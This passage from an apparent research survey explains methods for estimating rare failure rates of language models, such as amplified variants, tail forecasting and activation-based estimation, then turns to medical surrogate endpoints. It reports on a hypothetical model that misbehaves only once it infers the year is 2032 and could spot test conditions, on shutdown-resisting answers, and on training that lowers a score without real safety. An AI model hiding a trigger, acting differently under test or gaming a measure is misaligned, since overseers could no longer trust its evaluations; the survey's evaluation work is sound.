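The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. The less safe variant was a copy with the refusal direction removed. They took requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. Extrapolation predicted this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling. But the test measured only how well each method separated those requests from the rest, so a method could score perfectly even if all its estimated rates were wrong by the same factor. The importance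 sampling here also lacked the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* applies the same idea to testing whether a safety measure worked. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (trained it further on selected examples) to compare two secret codes securely. The model fails when it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs of each version were too few to show whether the fine-tuning had made the failure rarer, but a few hundred thousand runs in total showed that it had. ALE is meant to estimate both rates from about a thousand graded runs.

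The fine-tuning itself supplies the less safe variant. It raised the log-probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others. The researchers reverse this change and then continue in the same direction, past the original model:

$$\log p_\lambda(u)=\log p_{\text{old}}(u)+\lambda\,[\log p_{\text{old}}(u)-\log p_{\text{new}}(u)]-\log Z$$

Here $u$ is a possible next token, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\lambda=0$ gives the original. Higher values of $\lambda$ should make the failure more common.

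The researchers next choose $\lambda$. If it is too low, failures are still rare, and if it is too high, nearly every run fails and the line flattens. To find a good value, they sample a few runs at each of many values and measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original's, which doesn't require grading the runs. This is usually enough to find where the straight part of the line ends.

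They then grade one batch of 1,024 runs at the chosen value. The batch gives the failure rate at that point and also the slope of the line. Because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, calculus gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log P(\lambda)=\sum_{y\in F}\frac{p_\lambda(y)}{P(\lambda)}\;\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log p_\lambda(y)$$

The right-hand side is the average, over failing replies, of how fast each reply's log-probability rises with $\lambda$. The researchers can calculate it from the token probabilities of the failures in the batch. If the amplified coding agent deleted the file in 10% of sessions at $\lambda=4$, and the slope was a factor of ten per unit of $\lambda$, the line would give a failure rate of one in 100,000 for the old agent and one in a million for the new one.

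The researchers compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest of which was a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by counting.

A developer who wants to know whether training worked needs the ratio between the two versions. For five pairs of models that wrote whole functions, the published counts and estimates are enough to work it out:

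| Security flaw | Reduction by direct count | Reduction by ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Login-token (JWT) errors | 13-fold | 11-fold |
| Encryption starting value (CBC IV) | 33-fold | 125-fold |
| File loader (YAML) | 43-fold | 73-fold |
| Key size (DSA) | 80-fold | 52-fold |
| Search-pattern input (regex) | 150-fold | 92-fold |

ALE showed a reduction every time and estimated its size to within a factor of four, though the direct counts are uncertain too, since one of them is based on only five failures in the newer version. Finding a reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because ALE can't show that training made failures more common. On a straight line, the ratio between the two versions depends only on the slope, and ALE gives no estimate when the slope is zero or negative. As a cross-check, the researchers also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same batch, which could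 show an increase.

### Methods that start from the real model alone

Some methods don't need a ready-made variant. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the real model but concentrates on replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose the company starts 100 sessions, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few steps two look suspicious. It continues with 50 copies drawn from the two suspicious sessions and 50 sessions drawn from the other 98. The suspicious group still has a total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. Each copy that ends in a deletion adds 0.0004 to the estimated rate. The company can repeat this regrouping several times before the sessions end.

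The estimate is unbiased no matter how the company groups the sessions, but its precision depends on the grouping. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Their best grouping, which used the model's activations early in the story and a grader's score later, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping at random was less than a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping and 14,336 samples per run, estimates varied between runs by more than the rate itself.

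They also compared their method with Angell and colleagues' method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and theirs had smaller errors. The failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so this was a weak test of how well the methods estimate rare failures.

A clear advantage of weighted ensemble sampling is that evaluators can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered their threshold for calling a story toxic, the true rate rose more than sixfold. Regrading their weighted ensemble samples gave estimates within 15% of the new rate, while samples from a steered variant gave an estimate 58% too low. The coding agent's company would face the same problem if it built a variant that deletes files and then decided that emptying a file also counts as a failure.

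Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a finished reply and revise it repeatedly. At each step they cut the reply short, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result using a rule that favours extreme scores on some scale. They know how strongly the rule favours these scores, so they can correct for it afterwards. They tested this on a small story model, with reading difficulty as the scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common stages. If there are five stages and a tenth of the samples that reach each one get through it, one in 100,000 gets through all five. Both approaches need a score that measures how close a reply came to failing, and it is not obvious how to score a session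 in which the agent deleted nothing.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model in small steps until it fails often, then use it for importance sampling. Unlike steering, this method doesn't need examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is very rare. It uses a signal available in every reply, such as the probability of issuing a delete command. Each training step raises this signal but penalises the copy for moving away from the original model. The penalty becomes stronger when the importance weights start to vary too much.

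The tests covered more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a particular token in text generated by GPT-2 Small or a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. These events matter little in themselves, but researchers can calculate their true probabilities precisely from the models' next-token probabilities, even at one in a billion. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The signal in these tests was also unusually good because it was the probability of the token that defined the event. A delete command is a weaker signal because most delete commands remove files nobody wanted to keep.

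### When the variant fails in a different way

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model insults its users. The real model calls the user a buffoon once in 100,000 replies and a numbskull once in a million. The less safe variant often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Blending in more of the variant makes "numbskull" more common and leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, so the extrapolated line gives a rate of one in a million, although the true rate for the two insults combined is 11 in a million.

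Importance sampling would usually give the same wrong answer. If the variant says "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies, as the real model does, then 99% of batches of 1,000 will not contain the word, and the estimate will be about one in a million. In the other 1% of batches, a single "buffoon" with a weight of one will raise the estimate to about one in 1,000. The estimates are right on average, but each one is either much too low or much too high.

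Yang and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2}=\frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the variant's failure rate, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the real model's. If the variant outputs "numbskull" in half of its replies, $r$ is high, but $\chi^2$ is about 41,000. A standard error of 10% would then require about 8 million replies from the variant, compared with 9 million from the real model.

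The evaluator can't tell from the batch whether the variant misses an important kind of failure. If "numbskull" is the only insult in the batch, every failure has much the same weight and the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues warn that similar weights among the failures in a batch do not show that the variant produces all the important kinds.

The tests of ALE had a similar result. The fine-tuned model for the CBC IV flaw failed in about 1.2 runs in 10,000, and the amplified model produced none of the programs from those failed runs. Two importance-sampling estimates were each more than 60 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. Importance sampling was more accurate when the amplified model reproduced nearly all of the real failures. But the researchers could check this only because they had counted the real failures directly, which an evaluator normally can't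 do.

The YAML task is an even clearer case. Its test is meant to detect programs that use an unsafe file loader. The researchers counted 13 failures directly in two fine-tuned versions of the model, but all 13 programs used the safe loader and failed only because they did not catch a particular error. Extrapolation was within 14% of the direct count for one version and about eight times too low for the other, so the closer result may have been luck.

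The line can also bend. When the researchers measured one unit of $\lambda$ above the chosen point, only 6 of 35 estimates were correct to within a factor of three. The 41 published comparisons also exclude a pair whose amplified model failed in 698 of 1,024 runs. Extrapolation would have overestimated that pair's two rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the runs fail, but the researchers added this rule after counting the pair's failures directly.

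As a precaution, a company can build variants in several different ways, so that they are less likely to all miss the same kind of failure. It can also test the whole procedure on a more common failure that it can count directly. Testing filters requires extra care because a less safe variant may misbehave more blatantly than the real model, which could make a filter that catches blatant failures look better than it is.

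Outside evaluators often can't use these methods, because most require the model's token probabilities and steering also requires access to its internal activations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's replies, which they used on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it estimates how often artificially generated prompts lead to extremely long replies, and they caution that the results don't show how often this happens in real use.

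### Changing the wording

An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request may be badly wrong for another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

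Picking the highest of 25 estimates somewhat exaggerates the effect of wording, and 10,000 replies are too few to check a rate of one in 8 million. But direct sampling confirmed that the effect is large. The researchers sampled 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama produced at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

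Even a very precise estimate of the coding agent's failure rate on one task would reveal little about its rate across all customers. The company could instead run the variant once on each of many tasks and use the weighted average of the results to estimate the average failure rate. But the variant makes failures more common only on the tasks in the sample, so the company could still miss the few tasks that cause most of the deletions.

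## Forecasting failures that only rare requests trigger

Even if a test set contains none of the few tasks that cause most of the coding agent's deletions, some tasks in the set come closer to causing a deletion than others. Jones and colleagues use the tasks that come closest to forecast how risky the worst requests will be in a much larger deployment.

### Why the riskiest requests matter most

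An ordinary test sends each request once and records a pass or a failure. This reveals little about the request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the target failure. A request with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a deletion and one with a one-in-a-billion chance will both almost certainly pass.

The tasks with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 tasks have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deletion, and the remaining task has a one-in-100 chance. The overall failure rate is about one in 91,000, and that remaining task causes 91% of the deletions.

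Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the top of the distribution, and they use it to answer several questions. One is how high the highest elicitation probability will be among $n$ requests. Another is what share of requests will exceed some threshold, such as failing more than half the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send $n$ requests once each, which is

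$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of request $i$. This chance can be high even if no single request is especially risky.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The method starts by converting each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Riskier requests have higher scores. The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can extend indefinitely without forecasting a probability above one.

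Next comes the survival function $S(\psi)$, the share of requests that score above $\psi$. In a test of 1,000 requests, the method assigns the highest score a survival of about one in 1,000, the second highest two in 1,000, and so on. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the score that one request in $n$ exceeds, set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve:

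$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and then $\log S$ is nearly straight at the highest values. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that elicitation probabilities should behave this way, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

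Suppose the company measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 coding tasks, and the ten highest lie exactly on a line. Four of them appear below, followed by the forecasts:

| Share of tasks at least this risky | Chance of a deletion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tenth highest in the test) | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 200 (fifth highest) | 1 in 4,700 | −2.13 |
| 1 in 500 (second highest) | 1 in 1,900 | −2.02 |
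| 1 in 1,000 (highest) | 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 180 | −1.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 | −1.36 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 18 | −1.07 |

Here $a$ is about −8.0 and $b$ about −22.4. The score rises by 0.29 each time tasks become ten times rarer. If the same line described all tasks, the overall failure rate would be about one in 130,000, and the riskiest 1% of tasks would cause about 70% of the deletions.

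Real scores scatter around the line, and with only ten points the forecast is sensitive to each of them. If the riskiest test task had a one-in-300 chance of a deletion instead of one in 1,000, and the other nine tasks stayed the same, the forecast for the one-in-a-million task would rise from 5% to 23%.

The company also needs a way to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer sessions. Running each of 1,000 tasks 10,000 times would take ten million sessions, more than comparing the old and new agents directly. The company could reduce this number by stopping early on tasks that are clearly not among the riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest, or by using importance sampling on each task.

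### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests designed to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the true value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

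The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average (on a log scale). Larger test sets reduced the error. For a deployment of 10,000 requests, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test requests to about 19 with 1,000.

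Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues found that the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline probably underestimated more often because its curve depends mostly on typical requests.

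In these tests, a failure meant producing one particular sentence, such as a statement naming an ingredient. The researchers could calculate that sentence's probability in a single pass through the model, without sampling any replies. But a model can give the same information in many other ways, so this probability may be far below the chance of a harmful reply. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be the probability of one exact delete command.

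Forecasts in a smaller experiment were closer to the real outcome. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The error was smaller partly because a few hundred replies can measure only fairly high probabilities, which leave less room for error on a log scale.

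Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary use. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest chance that any of these prompts would lead the model to choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline.

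In all of these tests, the test and deployment requests came from the same source, and no deployment was more than 1,000 times the size of its test set. A company with 1,000 test tasks and 10 million sessions a week would have to extrapolate ten times further.

Angell and colleagues addressed the problem of the fixed sentence by estimating the chance that their less safe variants would give any harmful reply. They pooled their 7,725 reworded requests, used a random 30% as the test set, and accurately forecast the highest chance among the rest, which served as the deployment set. This forecast was easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. The random split also meant that most of the original requests had rewordings in both sets.

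### Why a forecast can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors in these forecasts come from. Even if the top scores of all possible requests lie on a straight line, the forecast tends to be too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the score that one request in 1,000 exceeds. That score's true rarity varies by chance, and on a log scale it is usually rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too quickly. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 4.6 times that size. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes this bias but not the random scatter.

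The true curve may also bend, which would make the forecast too low if the scores of rarer requests climb faster than the line and too high if they level off.

The most worrying error occurs when the test set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of request. Suppose one coding task in 100,000 involves a linked folder, and the agent deletes a protected file in half of its sessions on such tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The company would then forecast from the ordinary tasks in the table that the riskiest task in 100,000 has a one-in-49 chance of a deletion, when the true chance is one in two. With 10 million sessions a week, linked folders would cause about 50 deletions, with no sign of this risk in the test scores.

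Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real requests, using toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A failure was a reply that started with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 other prompts.

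Jones and colleagues found the opposite, since most of their forecasts were too high. One possible reason is that a single model wrote all the requests about each substance from the same instructions, so they may have been less varied than prompts from real users.

The abstract of an earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described the usual over-prediction as "the safety-favorable direction". According to the later version, the over-prediction isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, how far the forecast extrapolates and the shape of the curve. A company that wants a margin can add one of known size to an accurate forecast.

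### Training the model to be easier to forecast

A better forecasting formula can't help if ordinary tasks provide no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They start with a large set of requests and repeatedly split it at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. Each time, they forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it.

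A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one early run, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore excludes any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a request's risk score.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were much stronger attacks. The test sets of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while the deployment sets of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell about 60-fold, so the error itself became roughly eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

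The second test used a program that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Training for forecastability reduced the forecasts' squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it 15-fold. Correcting the forecasts afterwards, using the errors on the training tasks, raised the reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

Besides changing the forecast, the training in the password game lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a harder version of the game, the forecast improved because the training squeezed the scores closer together, and a measure that adjusts for this showed no improvement. A gentler version of the training, which keeps the scores near their original values, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. Nearly all of the improvement on WildChat remained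 after the same adjustment for squeezing.

This training may also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

For the coding agent, the main difficulty is that training needs a large set of scored tasks that already includes the rare, dangerous kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on new examples of the kinds used in training. If the company has never thought of linked folders, its training set may not contain any tasks that involve them.

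### Looking inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's internal activations. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes its first experiments, from 2024, which fed random strings of tokens to very small language models with one, two or four layers. A "failure" meant that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. ARC chose tokens for which this happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. It allowed each method the computing power of about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually have found no failures.

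Some of the methods applied importance sampling to the inputs instead of the replies. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, works on the activations just before the model's output. It splits each activation into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. With 65,000 inputs, this gives more than four billion combinations, and a sorting trick lets it count those that produce the chosen token without checking each one.

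The importance-sampling methods gave the most accurate estimates. Quadratic logit decomposition came second, well ahead of plain sampling. ARC is still more interested in methods that use activations, because importance sampling fails if it can't find an input that causes the failure. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a particular string, but we can estimate the string's probability by treating the output as random.

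*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies multilevel splitting to activations in the same small models, over the same range of probabilities. The method repeatedly keeps the activations that come closest to producing the chosen token and makes altered copies of them. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failures and estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Multilevel splitting was closer to the true probability on average, though its errors varied more from token to token.

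The best method depended on how errors were penalized. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting generally did best. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate.

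Both methods can count activations that no real text would produce, and the researchers caution that their estimates are "not certified bounds". Neither method is close to handling the coding agent, which has a far larger model and fails through a long series of actions rather than a single token. ARC has since moved to even simpler systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of certain neural networks from their parameters, without running them on any samples, but these networks are untrained and their parameters are random.

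### A failure with no near misses

Hilton's imagined model, which behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, shows why ARC wants to examine a model's internals. Forecasting from the highest scores would not detect this model, however many sessions from 2026 the company scored. The model's date check gives the same answer in all of those sessions, so none comes closer than another to triggering the change. The scores would reflect the model's ordinary mistakes, and extrapolating from them would predict worse mistakes of the same kind.

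Testers could put false dates on the documents they give the model. But a capable model might detect the false dates from other details, such as the president's name, and infer that it is in a test. The testers can't correct these details because they don't know what 2032 will be like.

Hilton proposes randomising the details, so that at least a few of the possible combinations would convince the model. Nobody would have to find those combinations. Suppose three neurons inside the model each respond to one detail, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. If each is active on one document in 1,000, independently of the others, all three are active together on one in a billion. A method that detected this structure could calculate that figure from several thousand documents, even if the model misbehaved on none of them.

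No existing method can do this for a large language model, and the testers would still have to choose what to randomise. When an audience member asked how to find a distribution that includes the trigger, Hilton gave the example of randomising the president's name and other details. That works only if the trigger is within the range the testers cover. If they randomised names and places but set every document in 2026, even a perfect estimate would miss the change in 2032.

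## When a surrogate endpoint can stand in for the real outcome, and how surrogates misled medicine

The methods described so far are all meant to estimate the rate of the target failure itself. An evaluator who can't do that might instead measure something more common, such as how often the coding agent deletes any file without asking first. Medical researchers have used such substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, for decades. Some surrogates have reliably predicted what a treatment would do for patients, but others led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed people.

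### Why correlation is not enough

Bowel cancer patients whose tumours shrink during chemotherapy tend to live longer than those whose tumours don't, but a treatment that shrinks more tumours doesn't necessarily extend lives. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients. Adding a second drug, leucovorin, to the standard one raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank by at least half from 11% to 23%, but survival hardly changed. Few of the tumours disappeared completely, and the treatment's toxicity may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

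"A correlate does not a surrogate make", as Fleming and DeMets put it. The correlation compares patients who received the same treatment, whereas a trial has to compare treatments. A treatment can even improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose that doctors give a drug for irregular heartbeats to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000:

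| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose heartbeat becomes regular | 300 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 6 (2%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients whose heartbeat stays irregular | 700 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 42 (6%) | 24 (12%) |
| All deaths | 48 | 72 |

In both groups, patients with a regular heartbeat are less likely to die, and the drug gives many more patients a regular heartbeat. From the placebo group's death rates alone, we would predict 28 deaths on the drug. There are 72 because the drug is also toxic, and the toxicity kills more patients than the regular heartbeats save.

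### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a standard that this surrogate would fail. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, and let $f(T|Z)$ be the probability distribution of the outcome for patients on a given treatment. Prentice called $S$ a surrogate only if a test for an effect on $S$ is also a valid test for an effect on $T$. In the notation of Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, this means

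$$f(S|Z)=f(S)\iff f(T|Z)=f(T)$$

Checking this directly would take many trials, so Prentice also gave a criterion that researchers can examine within a single trial:

$$f(T|S,Z)=f(T|S)$$

In words, the criterion requires that once we know a patient's surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, or the criterion would be trivial. In the table above, a patient with a regular heartbeat has a 2% chance of dying on the placebo and 6% on the drug. The treatment still matters once we know the surrogate, so the criterion fails.

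Whether a surrogate meets this criterion can depend on the treatment. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, smoking habits could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the cancer.

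The criterion is hard to verify because it requires showing that no effect remains after accounting for the surrogate, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. If the trial in the table had a tenth as many patients, we would expect about five deaths among the 80 patients with a regular heartbeat who took the drug, and fewer than one among the 30 who took the placebo. A statistical test would probably find no significant difference, so the surrogate would appear to meet the criterion.

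Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by estimating what proportion of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. They calculate the effect on the outcome, $\beta$, then adjust for the surrogate and recalculate it to get $\beta_S$. The proportion explained is $1-\beta_S/\beta$, which should be close to one for a good surrogate. Buyse and colleagues tried this on two ovarian cancer trials, using the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. The effect on survival was 0.149 before adjustment and −0.051 after it, so the surrogate "explained" 134% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%.

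Comparing patients with the same surrogate value also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. Patients whose heartbeat becomes regular on a drug may include severe cases that would have stayed irregular on a placebo. If they die at a higher rate than placebo patients with a regular heartbeat, this may be because they were sicker to begin with.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often surrogates would meet his criterion. He pointed to a large trial in which patients' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected.

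### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed using many trials to check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Each trial $i$ provides one point, with its effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome, $\beta_i$, on the vertical axis. In its simplest form, the method fits a line through the points:

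$$\beta_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\alpha_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance of trial $i$ from the line. If the points lie close to the line, researchers can measure a new treatment's effect on the surrogate and use the line to estimate its effect on the outcome. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line accounts for.

For ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues had only four trials, so they split the two larger ones by treatment centre to get 50 points. The $R^2$ between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the real outcome was 0.94. However, both effects in a small centre were estimated from the same few patients, so a group that happened to do well would make both look better and push the points towards a line. A model that allows for this gave a similar $R^2$ of 0.95, but the estimate was much less certain,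 with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017.

The method gave a less encouraging result for a disease that gradually destroys central vision. The surrogate was the change in eyesight after six months, and the outcome was the change after a year. Although these were the same measurement taken six months apart, the $R^2$ across 36 centres was only 0.69, which Buyse and colleagues judged too low.

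Doctors also need to know how large an effect on the surrogate is large enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, defined the threshold as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated it from ten trials with 10,255 patients who had early bowel cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died, and the outcome was survival. They measured effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio (HR) of 0.80 means that, at any given time, patients on the new treatment have the event at 80% of the rate in the control group. The fitted line was

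$$\log \mathrm{HR}_{\text{survival}}=0.02+0.97\,\log \mathrm{HR}_{\text{surrogate}}$$

A treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.80 on the surrogate would therefore have a predicted hazard ratio of 0.82 for death. The line predicts some benefit for any surrogate hazard ratio below about 0.98. But a new trial will not fall exactly on the line, so Buyse and colleagues drew 95% prediction limits around it. These limits rule out zero benefit only when the surrogate hazard ratio is below 0.93, which is the threshold. The new trial's estimate is also uncertain, so its whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93.

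The result for advanced bowel cancer was more fragile. Ten trials with 3,089 patients gave a threshold of 0.86, but leaving out a single trial of 150 patients lowered it to 0.77. The researchers found no fault in that trial that justified excluding it. They also refitted the line using a method that gives outlying trials less weight. For a treatment that reduced the rate of progression or death by 20%, the original line predicted 14% fewer deaths and the new one predicted 6% fewer.

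Even a line that fits well describes only the treatments in the earlier trials. The bowel cancer trials tested conventional chemotherapy, and the researchers noted that newer drugs, such as antibodies, work differently. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues called it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment would follow the same line as the old ones. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, allow the relationship between surrogate and outcome to differ from those in completed studies, and estimate the probability that the new treatment will improve the surrogate but harm patients. Their method still needs several completed studies that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

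### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Fleming and DeMets drew a diagram for each of four causal explanations of why a surrogate might fail:

| Cause of the failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The surrogate accompanies the disease but does not lead to the outcome | Improving the surrogate does not help patients |
| The disease causes harm by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate | The surrogate exaggerates the benefit |
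| The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is insensitive to its effect | The surrogate hides a real benefit |
| The treatment has other effects, unrelated to the disease process | The surrogate can improve while patients get worse |

Relying on surrogate endpoints nearly caused researchers to miss an effective treatment for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Doctors expected the drug interferon-gamma to restore the cells' ability to kill bacteria. Researchers originally planned a short trial that would measure only this ability and a related chemical reaction. Before the trial began, they extended it so that they could count serious infections. The drug reduced these infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on either surrogate.

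Fleming and DeMets thought that when a surrogate failed, the most plausible explanation was usually that the treatment had unintended effects. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, for example, sodium fluoride increased the density of spinal bones by 35%. But the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The trial's researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle.

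### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

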